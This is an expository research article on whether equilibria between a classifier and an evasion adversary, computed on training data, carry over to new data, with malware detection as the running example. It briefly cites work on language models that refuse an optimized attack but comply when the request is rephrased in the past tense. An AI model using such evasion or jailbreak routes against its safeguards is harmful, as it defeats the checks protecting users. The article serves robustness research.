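# Do learner–adversary equilibria computed on training samples generalize to new data?

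## The training game, the population game and what it means for an equilibrium to carry over

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and a malware detector sorts files into harmless and malicious. Most classifiers now come from machine learning, in which an algorithm receives a sample of labelled examples and picks a rule that fits them from a large family of candidates. People who profit from a wrong label have a reason to alter their inputs until the classifier errs. A malware author can pad a file with unused bytes or rename its sections without changing what the program does. Security researchers call this evasion and the altered inputs adversarial examples.

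A common defence is to simulate the attack during training. An artificial adversary alters each training example as harmfully as it can, and the learner fits the altered examples. This is a game in the mathematical sense, between two players with opposing objectives, and a successful training run ends at or near an equilibrium. But training uses only a finite sample. Real attackers try to evade the detector after the vendor has shipped it, using files the learner never saw, and the training equilibrium may be a poor solution to the game they play.

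### Two games with the same rules

In the malware example, let x be a file, y its correct label and h the detector, so that h(x) is the label the detector assigns. The adversary may replace x with any member of a perturbation set U(x), which contains the altered versions available to it. If x is malicious, U(x) contains the variants that still do their damage, and if x is harmless, U(x) can contain only x, because the file's author isn't trying to evade detection. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) requires only that U(x) never be empty. In research on images, U(x) is usually a small ball around x, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount.

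The robust loss is the detector's loss on the worst member of that set. If the loss simply counts errors, then

L(h; x, y) = max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y],

which is 1 if any available variant fools the detector and 0 if none does. Averaging over a training sample of n files gives the training robust risk,

R̂(h) = (1/n) · [L(h; x₁, y₁) + … + L(h; xₙ, yₙ)],

and taking the expectation over a fresh file from the data distribution D gives the population robust risk,

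R(h) = E[L(h; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The payoff is R̂ in the training game and R in the population game. The learner minimizes the payoff and the adversary maximizes it, so both games are zero-sum.

The formulas assume that the training files and the files met later are independent draws from the same D. Montasser and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and add that their adversary acts only at test time, so nobody has tampered with the training set. The adversary may change each file, but not which kinds of file turn up. This is a strong assumption for malware, since malware writers create new families as well as disguising old ones. It can be hard to tell a new kind of input from a disguised old one, and the same problem arises with language models. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, discuss models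 that refuse a carefully optimized attack and then comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense. They treat the rephrased request as an ordinary draw from natural language that a small training set missed. One could equally call it a perturbation that U(x) left out, in which case more training data of the old kind would not be the obvious fix.

### How learners play the training game

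Learning theory studies an idealized player, the robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), which picks the classifier with the lowest training robust risk in a given class. RERM is a proper learner, meaning it must output a member of the class. An improper learner may output a classifier outside the class, such as a majority vote of several classifiers.

The VC dimension of a class, the usual measure of how rich it is, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of detectors that flag every file whose suspicion score exceeds some threshold has VC dimension 1. These detectors can give any single file either label, but no threshold flags the lower-scoring of two files and passes the higher-scoring one. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence.

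No practical method finds the exact minimum for neural networks, so engineers approximate it with adversarial training. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, searches for perturbations that raise the current network's loss, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. The search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves it back into U(x) if it has left, and repeats, often ten or twenty times. An error count gives no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute. PGD also needs inputs that can change by small amounts, such as pixels. The bytes of a program mostly can't be changed this way, so attacks on malware detectors often need other kinds of search.

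PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the training robust risk measured with it is a lower bound on the true training robust risk. A network can therefore appear to have solved the training game when a better attack on the same training files would break it. This is a failure of optimization, and collecting more files would not necessarily fix it.

### Who moves first, and which equilibria exist

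The vendor ships the detector, and the evader then studies it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other plays its best strategy against it, called a best response. A Stackelberg equilibrium of the training game consists of a classifier that minimizes R̂ and a worst-case perturbation of every training file. RERM is written as a minimization, but it solves this game because the maximum inside the robust loss already accounts for the adversary's best response.

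In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by deviating alone, so the learner's classifier must also be the best one against the particular perturbations that the adversary has chosen. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), in a zero-sum game where the order of moves does not affect the value, every Stackelberg equilibrium is a saddle point, which is a Nash equilibrium, and the reverse also holds. If the order does matter, the player who moves first does worse than by moving second. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that when a defender openly commits to one fixed model, the attacker can get at least the Nash payoff. But moving first does not always hurt the defender. In one of that paper's games on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, attacker and defender each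 had a choice of models, the game had a Nash equilibrium without randomization, and the attacker's expected payoff was the same whether or not the defender moved first.

In practice, researchers settle for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small stated amount by changing only its own strategy. In *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2021) add up what each player could gain by switching to its best response, and call the pair of strategies an ε-equilibrium if the total is at most ε.

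*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the evasion game has a Nash equilibrium only if both players randomize. Half of all examples sit at 0 on a number line and carry the label −1. The other half carry the label +1 and are split evenly between the points −1 and 1. The adversary may move any example by at most 1. The learner has two classifiers, one that answers +1 only to the left of −½ and one that answers +1 only to the right of ½. Either classifier alone errs on a quarter of the examples without an adversary and on all of them with one. If the learner tosses a coin between the two, the adversary must guess which way to push the examples at 0, and the error falls to ¾. If the adversary always pushes them right, the learner can switch to the left-hand classifier and cut the error to ½, but the adversary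 can then push left instead. They reach an equilibrium only when the adversary also tosses a coin, and then neither can improve on an error of ¾. The restriction to two classifiers matters, because a rule that always answered −1 would err on only half of the examples.

In a pure equilibrium, neither the learner nor the adversary randomizes. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters* that no such equilibrium exists when the loss counts errors and the adversary is penalized even slightly for perturbing. Such an adversary moves only the examples that it can push over the decision boundary. This removes one class from a strip beside the boundary and leaves the other class in the majority there, so the learner does better to relabel the strip. Relabelling moves the boundary, so the adversary's old attack is no longer its best one.

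The result depends on the penalty for perturbing. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) proved that a pure equilibrium exists for two-class problems in Euclidean space when the adversary can perturb inputs up to a fixed distance without penalty and the learner can choose any decision region. Their adversary chooses a whole shifted distribution, so even a pure strategy can perturb identical files in different ways. A real learner's fixed architecture limits the regions it can choose, so a pure equilibrium is not guaranteed for trained classifiers.

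Randomization removes most of the difficulty of guaranteeing an equilibrium. If both players have finitely many strategies, a classical theorem guarantees an equilibrium in randomized (mixed) strategies, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) applies it to a game between a defender and an attacker. Meunier and colleagues covered infinite families such as neural networks. They showed that, for bounded losses that meet a mild continuity condition, the order of moves does not matter if both sides may randomize, and the game has a δ-approximate equilibrium for every δ > 0. Their theorem holds for any data distribution, including the one that puts weight 1/n on each training file. The training game and the population game therefore both have approximate equilibria, so it makes sense to ask how these equilibria are related.

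### Only the learner's strategy carries over

The learner's strategy is a rule that gives an answer for every possible file, while the adversary's strategy in the training game is a list with one entry for each training file. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, write this list as (ν₁, …, νₙ), where νᵢ is the distribution from which the adversary draws its version of file i. If the sample holds 10,000 malicious files, the list holds 10,000 distributions. It has no entry for a file outside the sample, such as a ransomware program that someone compiles next month.

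An equilibrium of the training game therefore cannot carry over as a pair, because the adversary's strategy is not defined on new data. A real evader does not need that strategy anyway, since the evader has the new file, can often probe the detector, and works out a best response for that file. Against a fixed learner, the evader does not need to randomize, because moving each example to a single worst point for the learner is already optimal, as Meunier and colleagues note.

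Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022) point out in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* that the adversary can maximize the loss on each example separately, because perturbing one example does not affect the loss at any other. The maximum of the average loss therefore equals the average of the maximum losses. This makes the game an ordinary problem of minimizing an expected loss, with the robust loss in place of the usual one, so the standard tools of statistics apply.

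Other games between a learner and an adversary lack this property. If the malware author had to run every file through the same packing tool, the training adversary would pick the tool that happens to do the most harm on this sample, and the training risk would on average equal or exceed the population risk. Generative adversarial networks have the same structure, because a single discriminator judges all examples. Ozdaglar and colleagues constructed a game with a shared adversary in which the training risk never falls below the population risk, but the learner's trained solution is still on average at least 0.02 worse than the best one, on a loss whose minimum is −0.5. In the evasion game, the training risk instead understates the population risk on average.

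### Value, gap and excess

Let ĥ be the classifier that training produces. Write v̂ for the value of the training game, which is the lowest training robust risk in the class, and v for the value of the population game, the lowest population robust risk in the class. "Does the equilibrium generalize?" can then mean any of three things:

- Are the values close? This compares v̂ with v and does not involve ĥ.
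- Is the robust generalization gap, R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ), small? Then performance in training is an honest forecast of performance in the field.
- Is the excess robust risk, R(ĥ) − v, small? Then no other classifier in the class would have done much better in the field.

If ĥ minimizes the training robust risk exactly, a simple identity ties them together:

gap = excess + (v − v̂).

Ozdaglar and colleagues show that the last term is never negative on average. The best classifier for the population averages a score of v across samples, and the minimizer for each sample scores at least as well on that sample, so v̂ averages at most v. For exact minimizers, a small average gap therefore guarantees a small average excess, but the converse is false.

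An invented example shows how much the gap and the excess can differ. A detector has a robust error of 0% on its training files and 42% on new ones, where the best detector in its class would have 40%. The gap between training and new error is therefore 42 percentage points, but the excess over the best detector is only 2. The training game's value was far too low as an estimate of error on new files, yet the learner's strategy is nearly the best available, so replacing the detector because of the gap would gain little.

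A strong attack can produce a floor as high as 40%. If an author can turn a malicious file into an exact copy of a harmless one, no rule gets both right. Pydi and Jog observe that when the adversary can move both classes, robust risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least twice the attack radius apart. A finite sample may leave wide spaces between its files even where the full distribution leaves none, and a flexible classifier can then reach 0% in training. Label noise has a similar effect. *Does Order Matter* (2026) considers predictors with squared loss whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, against an adversary of radius ρ. If the labels contain noise of variance σ² and the predictor fits its unperturbed training data perfectly, the gap is at least σ² − (Lρ)². With σ² = 0.25 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24, but the noise would also add 0.25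 to any other predictor's loss on new data.

The opposite pattern, a small gap with a large excess, occurs only when the learner falls short of the training minimum. A second invented detector has 30% robust error in training and 32% in the field, where 10% was possible, so its gap is 2 points and its excess is 22. Training never reached an equilibrium, so this is not a case of one failing to carry over. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) splits the excess into an optimization error and a generalization error. Its bounds show the first shrinking and the second growing with more training steps, which makes how long to train a statistical question too.

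The excess comes closest of the three quantities to what "carrying over" should mean. A classifier with excess ε is an ε-approximate solution of the population Stackelberg game, because the learner could gain at most ε by committing to a different classifier. A small excess is also the goal in learning theory. Montasser and colleagues call a class robustly learnable if, for any ε and δ, some finite number of examples is enough for a learner to come within ε of the best robust risk in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution.

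For a Nash equilibrium, the learner's strategy must also come within ε of the best mixture on the population. If the learner may randomize and its mixture meets this condition, then by the result of Meunier and colleagues, some adversary strategy forms an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium with it in the population game. A single fixed classifier may have no such adversary strategy. In the example on the number line, both classifiers err on everything, so each has zero excess among fixed choices, but each is still ¼ worse than the coin toss.

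Theorems can bound both the gap and the excess, often through uniform convergence, the property that training and population risk are close for every classifier in the class simultaneously. Experiments mostly measure the gap. Researchers estimate R(ĥ) by attacking held-out test files with PGD or AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the estimate is too low if the attack misses perturbations that cause errors. Computing the excess also requires v, which is unknown for real images or malware. When a network's robust error on test data rises late in training, a pattern called robust overfitting, researchers can measure at least part of the excess, because an earlier version of the same network had lower error.

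## Proofs that an equilibrium carries over when the players' strategies are limited

The most direct way to prove that a training equilibrium carries over is to show that the training game and the population game have nearly the same payoffs. If every classifier in the class performs about as well on the population as on the sample, the one that performs best on the sample must be close to the best on the population. That argument takes three lines, and most of the effort goes into showing that the payoffs are close, which is possible when the learner's choices are limited enough.

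### The argument line by line

Suppose that training and population robust risk differ by at most α for every classifier in the class simultaneously. Let ĥ be the trained classifier, whose training robust risk is within ε of the lowest in the class, and let h\* be the classifier with the lowest population robust risk, v. Then:

- R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + α, because the two risks of ĥ differ by at most α.
- R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h\*) + ε, because no classifier in the class beats ĥ by more than ε in training.
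- R̂(h\*) ≤ v + α, because the two risks of h\* also differ by at most α.

Chaining the three gives

R(ĥ) ≤ v + 2α + ε.

The excess robust risk is therefore at most 2α + ε, so ĥ is a (2α + ε)-approximate solution of the population Stackelberg game. More data shrinks α, and better optimization shrinks ε. Because ε is defined using the true worst case, it is larger than it appears if PGD misses harmful perturbations during training.

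The first line is the hardest to prove because the classifier ĥ depends on the sample, and the proof therefore has to cover every classifier that training might return. The third line concerns a single classifier, h\*, that does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, is enough to prove it. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the training robust error of h\* exceeds its population robust error by at most 1.2 percentage points, however rich the class is.

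For a finite class of K classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give α = √(log(2K/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. A vendor choosing among 1,000 fixed detectors with 10,000 files gets α = 0.023 at 95% confidence. If the vendor finds the exact training optimum, the chosen detector's robust error on new files is within 4.6 percentage points of the lowest among the thousand. With a million detectors, α would rise only to about 0.03.

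### Randomized classifiers

A learner that randomizes picks a mixture q and draws a classifier from it for each input. The adversary knows q but not the draw, so it needs one perturbation that works well against the whole mixture. Against each component separately, it could use a different perturbation. The robust loss of a mixture is therefore at most the average robust loss of its components, and it follows that

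R(q) ≤ average of R(h) over q ≤ average of R̂(h) over q + α.

This guarantee is valid but can be useless. In the earlier example on the number line, each classifier has a robust error of 1, and the coin toss between them has a robust error of ¾. The inequality only bounds the coin toss's error by 1 + α, which is uninformative because an error can never exceed 1. Even if the two risks are close for every single classifier, they need not be as close for mixtures.

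The three-line argument does work for mixtures if α bounds the difference for every mixture directly. Suppose the learner mixes two fixed classifiers, using the first with probability p. Every p is within 0.005 of one of the 101 values 0, 0.01, …, 1, and changing p by 0.005 changes the mixture's robust loss by at most 0.005 on any example. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the finite-class formula gives a bound of 0.02 for those 101 values, and adding 0.01 covers the values in between. So α is about 0.03, and the robust loss on the population of the best mixture in training is within about 0.06 of the lowest any mixture achieves. In the number-line game, its robust error would be at most 0.81, so it would be the learner's strategy in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

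### Bounding α for linear classifiers

Counting fails for infinite classes, and learning theorists often use Rademacher complexity instead. Give each training example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the classifier whose robust losses line up best with the signs:

Rad = average over signs of max over h of (1/n) · [σ₁L(h; x₁, y₁) + … + σₙL(h; xₙ, yₙ)].

A class that can match random signs can also match accidents of the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

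R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·Rad + 3·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

This covers only one direction, but that is the direction the first line of the argument needs.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out this quantity for linear classifiers, which compute a score w·x from d inputs and predict its sign. Their adversary may change every input by at most r, which is called an ℓ∞ perturbation. Its best attack is to move each input by r in the direction that hurts, and this lowers the score in favour of the correct label by r times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The robust loss therefore depends on

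y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁.

The second term is the same for every example, so in the Rademacher average it multiplies the sum of the random signs, whose size averages at most √n. If the learner must keep the ℓp norm of w below W, then ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W·d^(1−1/p). The complexity of the scores under attack is then at most

ordinary complexity + r·W·d^(1−1/p)/√n.

Yin and colleagues also proved that the complexity under attack is never below the ordinary complexity, nor below a constant times the added term. The published proof of this lower bound treats two maxima as equal when one can be larger. A symmetry argument repairs the proof but gives a smaller constant. The upper bound is unaffected, and its added term could be halved, because that term raises the maximum only when the signs sum to a negative number.

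The MNIST handwritten digits have 784 pixels and 60,000 training images. With r = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the added term depends on how the learner limits its weights:

| Norm limited to W | Added term | One non-zero weight, of size a | All 784 weights of size a |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of absolute weights) | 0.0004 W | 0.0004 a | 0.32 a |
| ℓ2 (root of the sum of squares) | 0.0114 W | 0.0114 a | 0.32 a |
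| ℓ∞ (largest absolute weight) | 0.32 W | 0.32 a | 0.32 a |

The last two columns set W to the norm of the weight vector in question. An ℓ1 limit removes the dependence on dimension, as Yin and colleagues emphasize, but it helps only if a classifier with few large weights can classify the data well. If the classifier uses all pixels equally, the three limits give the same figure.

Converting these figures into a risk bound requires multiplying them by two and by the steepest slope of the loss. With a slope of 1 and an ℓ2 limit of W = 1, the added term contributes 0.023, the ordinary complexity at most 0.229 (an image of 784 pixels has length at most 28), and the confidence term 0.017 at 95% confidence. Robust loss on new digits therefore exceeds robust loss in training by at most 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversary accounts for under a tenth of that. With W = 10 the bound exceeds 2,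 which is useless because the loss is never above 1.

Yin and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on 1,000 digits at 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, and the robust generalization gap grew with the number of pixels. They kept each image's overall length constant, so individual pixels were fainter at higher resolution while r stayed the same. This made the attack stronger relative to the image, as the √d in the ℓ2 bound would suggest. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced the gap. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extended the linear analysis to perturbations measured in any ℓp norm.

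### Halfspaces and the adversarial VC dimension

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, measured richness by VC dimension. They replaced each classifier with a corrupted version that gives a third answer, "always wrong", wherever the adversary can reach both labels. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which these corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If it equals D, RERM comes within ε of the best robust error in the class after at most a constant times

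(D·log(D/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples.

Halfspaces are linear classifiers with an adjustable threshold. On inputs with d features, their VC dimension is d + 1 without an adversary, and Cullina and colleagues proved that it stays at d + 1 under any bounded ℓp perturbation. Once the weights are suitably scaled, an example's signed distance from the boundary is a linear function of the weights and threshold. The classifier is right if this distance is positive or, when there is an adversary, if it exceeds the attack radius. The adversary changes the cut-off but adds no adjustable parameters, so halfspaces on 784-pixel images have VC dimension 785 with or without an adversary.

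This is compatible with the extra term that Yin and colleagues could not remove, because the two bounds treat the weights differently. The VC bound allows weights of any size and already grows with the number of inputs, d, even without an adversary. Yin and colleagues limit the size of the weights, which can make the ordinary bound independent of d, so the term added by the attack becomes noticeable. Neither result implies that the robust error will be low. A stronger adversary can raise the best achievable error v without changing the number of examples needed to approach it.

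Halfspaces are a favourable case. Cullina and colleagues also built a class with VC dimension 1 whose adversarial VC dimension is at least d, for any d. Each classifier answers +1 at a single grid point, its centre, and −1 everywhere else, and the adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1. In two dimensions, take the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both labelled −1. The adversary can move either point to (0, 0), so the classifier centred there errs on both. The classifier centred at (0, 1) errs only on the first point, the one at (1, 0) only on the second, and the one at (1, 1) on neither. These four classifiers produce every possible pattern of errors, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2, while the ordinary VC dimension is still 1 because no classifier answers +1 at two points. Montasser and colleagues found classes of finite VC dimension for which uniform convergence fails.

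### Deep networks

Proofs for deep networks usually remove one layer at a time and treat the output of the earlier layers as a fixed set of features. This method fails with an adversary because the worst perturbation depends on every layer, so changing the last layer changes the features that reach it. Early work avoided the problem by bounding a substitute for the robust loss. Yin and colleagues, for example, used a computable upper bound on that loss for networks with one hidden layer. Such results bound the population robust risk using the substitute's value on the training data, so they do not bound the robust generalization gap.

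Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first bound for the robust loss of networks of any depth. For l layers, a largest width of k (counting the input), inputs of norm at most B, and layers whose weights have root-sum-of-squares at most M₁, …, M_l, the complexity is at most a constant times

(B + r) · k · √(l·log l) · M₁·M₂·…·M_l / √n.

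The attack radius is only added to B, so Xiao and colleagues describe the bound as comparable to those without an adversary. Those bounds are also large. Doubling the weights in each layer of a ten-layer network multiplies the bound by 1,024. For a five-layer network on MNIST, k is at least 784, so k·√(l·log l)/√n is at least about 9. Even if the remaining factors multiplied to 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take roughly 500 million images.

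The formula may still include the factors that affect generalization. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, networks with larger weights tended to have larger robust generalization gaps. This correlation supports including the weights in the formula, but it does not test the size of the bound.

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, argues that robustness should not deteriorate merely because a network is larger, and bounds the difference between adversarial and ordinary complexity without factors for depth, width or the spread of the data. But the bound shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/d) rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. With 60,000 examples and 784 inputs, n^(−1/d) is 0.986, so extra data would hardly tighten the bound.

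### When the whole equilibrium carries over

In the evasion game, only the learner's half of the equilibrium can carry over. In other games, both players choose functions defined on new data, and the same argument covers the whole equilibrium. Suppose each player's payoff on the sample is within α of its population payoff for every combination of strategies, and no player can gain more than ε on the sample by deviating. On the population, a player's current payoff can be at most α lower than on the sample, and the payoff from deviating at most α higher, so no player can gain more than 2α + ε by deviating.

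A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a game of this kind, in which a generator network produces synthetic examples, such as images, and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) defines the neural net distance between two distributions as the best separation any discriminator in the class can achieve. If the discriminator has p parameters, a sample of order p·log(p/ε)/ε² is enough for the distance on the sample to be within ε of the distance on the population, ignoring constants that depend on the smoothness of the networks.

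By the same theorem, if the generator stores about p/ε² training samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and replays them at random, the discriminator can distinguish them from the true distribution by at most ε. For 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, that is a million samples, even though the true distribution may have exponentially many distinct kinds of example. More data would not help the discriminator, because it is limited by its size. Stricter measures of distance do detect the copying. For a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, Arora and colleagues showed that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution and a finite sample from it is always log 2, its maximum.

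Limiting the opponent's strategies makes a guarantee easier to prove but reduces what it covers. The generator's success carries over to new data, but only against discriminators of the same limited size. Similarly, a guarantee against evasion doesn't cover an attacker who uses a perturbation outside the allowed set U(x).

Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, later showed that no method can estimate this distance at a rate faster than 1/√n in the worst case. For ReLU networks, their lower bound also contains the product of the layer norms, so the product is not just an artefact of the proof, at least in that game.

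Lewis and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments*, carried over an equilibrium in a game from econometrics. A modeller wants to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome, and knows that the correct model's errors average zero at every value of some third variable, called an instrument. The adversary looks for violations by choosing among test functions, each of which weights some values of the instrument more heavily than others. The payoff is the squared weighted average of the errors. Each player repeatedly adjusts its strategy in response to the other, and after T rounds their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium on the sample. The same pair is an approximate equilibrium on the population, with an error made up of three parts:

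- an optimization error that shrinks like 1/√T
- a Rademacher term for the models and test functions together
- a confidence term that shrinks like 1/√n

The theorem requires a finite set of test functions and a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, so that following the gradient cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In their experiments, Lewis and Syrgkanis built the test functions from clusters in the data and used deep networks, for which the loss is not convex in the parameters. Their method often estimated the effect better than the alternatives, but the theorem does not explain this result.

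### A game where learning alone is easy and learning together fails

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Regression Equilibrium*, studied companies that compete to make predictions, such as estimates of apartment prices. Each user pays one unit, which is split equally, on average, among the companies whose predictions fall within the user's tolerance. The game on any finite sample has an equilibrium without randomization, and the companies reach an approximate one by taking turns improving their strategies. If each company's strategies have finite pseudo-dimension, a version of VC dimension for numerical predictions, then with enough data the approximate equilibrium on the sample is also an approximate equilibrium for the population.

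For two companies using linear functions of 10 inputs, the paper's formula requires about 167 million users to guarantee a 0.1-equilibrium with 95% confidence.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also give an example of what can go wrong when one player's strategies are unlimited. Each user has an x between 0 and 2. The correct answer is 0 for the half of users with x below 1 and 1 for the other half, and only the correct answer satisfies a user. Players 2 and 3 can answer 0 to everyone or 1 to everyone. Player 1 can also use functions that answer 0 on any chosen set of points and correctly elsewhere. Each player could easily learn a best strategy if it were alone in the market.

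Suppose player 1 answers 0 on every sampled point and correctly everywhere else, while players 2 and 3 always answer 1. On the sample, player 1's strategy is identical to always answering 0. If a fraction s of the sampled users need the answer 1, player 2 earns s/2 and would earn (1 − s)/2 by switching to 0, so it has no reason to switch if s is above ½. But the sample is a negligible part of the population, where player 1 is right about almost everyone. In the population, player 2 shares the half of users who need the answer 1 with both other players and earns 1/6. By switching to 0, it would share the other half with player 1 alone and earn ¼. The same holds for player 3. The mistake cannot be detected from any finite sample, because player 1 could answer this way on the sampled points whether it always answers 0 or is correct everywhere else.

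This profile is not an equilibrium of the sample game, because player 1 gives up payoff on the sample to mislead the others and could earn more there by answering correctly. A small change to the example produces an exact equilibrium of the sample game that does not carry over to the population. Player 1 now answers correctly on the sampled points and 0 everywhere else, player 2 always answers 1, and player 3 always answers 0. If s is between 0.4 and 0.6, as it almost certainly is in a large sample, no player can gain on the sample by deviating. On the population, player 1 earns ¼ but could earn ½ by answering correctly everywhere. In both versions, player 1 can behave one way on the sample and another way elsewhere, which a finite pseudo-dimension would prevent given enough data.

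### Why the argument says little about large networks

Uniform convergence is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to carry over. The invented detector from earlier has a gap of 42 percentage points but an excess of only 2. Any valid α for its class must be at least 42 points, so the bound 2α on the excess is at least 84 points.

Measurements of real networks show a similar problem. Yin and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network with 96% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on the test images. If PGD measured both figures accurately, α for a class containing that network is at least about 49 points, and 2α is close to 100. A better proof of uniform convergence for the same class and sample size therefore could not give a useful guarantee. Xiao and colleagues report that methods from 2020 and 2021 narrowed the gap to about 20 points, with 80% robust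 accuracy on training images and 60% on test images. This does not reduce α for the original class, because that class still contains the first network.

A useful bound would have to exclude such networks, either by limiting the weights much more tightly or by covering only the classifiers that a particular training algorithm tends to reach, as stability bounds do.

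## Worst-case theory: when the best training solution fails and a vote of many succeeds

Uniform convergence can fail without harming the trained classifier, so its failure does not show whether the best solution of the training game does well on new data. Without an adversary, the best training solution always does well on new data, given enough examples, if the class has finite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that this guarantee fails with an adversary. They built a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfectly robust classifier, but no number of examples guarantees that a proper learner, including RERM, will find that classifier or anything close to it.

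### Three files and three detectors

The smallest case of the construction uses three malicious files, x₁, x₂ and x₃, no two of which share an altered version. The correct label for these files and all their altered versions is +1. The points z₁, z₂ and z₃ are altered versions of x₁, x₂ and x₃, respectively. The class has three detectors, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and each hᵢ outputs −1 at zᵢ and +1 everywhere else. An evader can therefore fool each detector by altering only one of the three files. No detector outputs −1 at two points, so the VC dimension is 1.

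Suppose that only two of the three files occur in the field, equally often, and that the learner sees one example, x₁. It can rule out h₁, which fails on x₁, but h₂ and h₃ both have a training robust risk of 0. If the second file in the field is x₂, then h₃ is perfect and h₂ fails half the time. If it is x₃, the reverse holds. The learner can't tell from the sample which case applies, so whichever of the two detectors it picks, its robust risk averages ¼ over the two cases.

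For a learner with n examples, take 3n files, of which 2n occur in the field. The class has one detector for every way of choosing n files to fail on, each with its own private points. The learner will pick a detector whose n failures are all on files it has not seen. But each unseen file occurs in the field with probability at least ½, so the detector fails on average on at least n/2 of the 2n field files, and the expected robust risk is again at least ¼. Since risk never exceeds 1, an average of at least ¼ means that it exceeds ⅛ with probability at least (¼ − ⅛)/(1 − ⅛) = 1/7. This gives the lemma of Montasser and colleagues that for every proper learner there is a distribution on which some detector in the class has zero robust risk, while the learner's choice has a robust risk above ⅛ with probability at least 1/7.

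The failure is much worse with other proportions. Suppose there are 10 million files, of which 100,000 chosen at random occur in the field, and each detector is robust on exactly 100,000 files. With 1,000 training examples, any proper learner's average robust risk is at least about 98%. The VC dimension is still 1, and the class still contains a perfect detector.

Montasser and colleagues combined the constructions for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on into a single class, so that the learner fails at every sample size. They also made each detector err on all the files that belong to the other constructions, so a learner gains nothing by using a detector from a different construction.

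The training game and the population game both have value 0, so the entire robust generalization gap is excess. More data from the same field would help with any one of these distributions, but however large the sample, there is another distribution for which it is too small.

It is unclear how much this matters for real classifiers. The perturbation sets in the proof are ordinary balls around each input, but the detectors are peculiar because they make errors at isolated points that nothing in the data explains. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any class of neural networks used in practice behaves this way.

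The same example also suggests a remedy, which is to take a majority vote of all three detectors in the three-file class. At most one of them answers −1 at any input, so the vote answers +1 everywhere and is perfectly robust, although an evader can beat each detector alone. The vote is not in the class, so only an improper learner can use it.

### A first learner that works

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation set. Theirs uses boosting, a method that builds an accurate vote out of mediocre classifiers. From here on, d stands for the VC dimension of the class, not for the number of inputs. When some classifier in the class has zero population robust risk, which theorists call the realizable case, the learner proceeds as follows:

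1. It runs RERM on every small subset of the training sample, with the subset size proportional to d.
2. It lists all altered versions of all the training examples. This list may be infinite, but the classifiers from the first step are finite in number, so the learner can keep one entry from each group that they all treat alike.
3. It puts weights on the entries, picks a classifier whose weighted error is below ⅓, shifts weight towards the entries that this classifier got wrong, and repeats.
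4. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the picked classifiers are right on every entry, so their majority vote has a training robust risk of 0.

The third step can always be completed. For any weights, there is a small set of entries such that every classifier in the class that labels them all correctly has a weighted error below ⅓. Training RERM on the files those entries came from produces such a classifier.

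A perfect training score does not by itself guarantee low risk on new data, as the three-file example showed. The guarantee comes from the vote depending on only a small part of the sample. If k of the n training examples are enough to reconstruct the vote, the other n − k are in effect a test set on which it makes no errors. Once we account for all the ways to choose the k examples, the vote's population robust risk is at most (k·ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − k), with probability at least 1 − δ.

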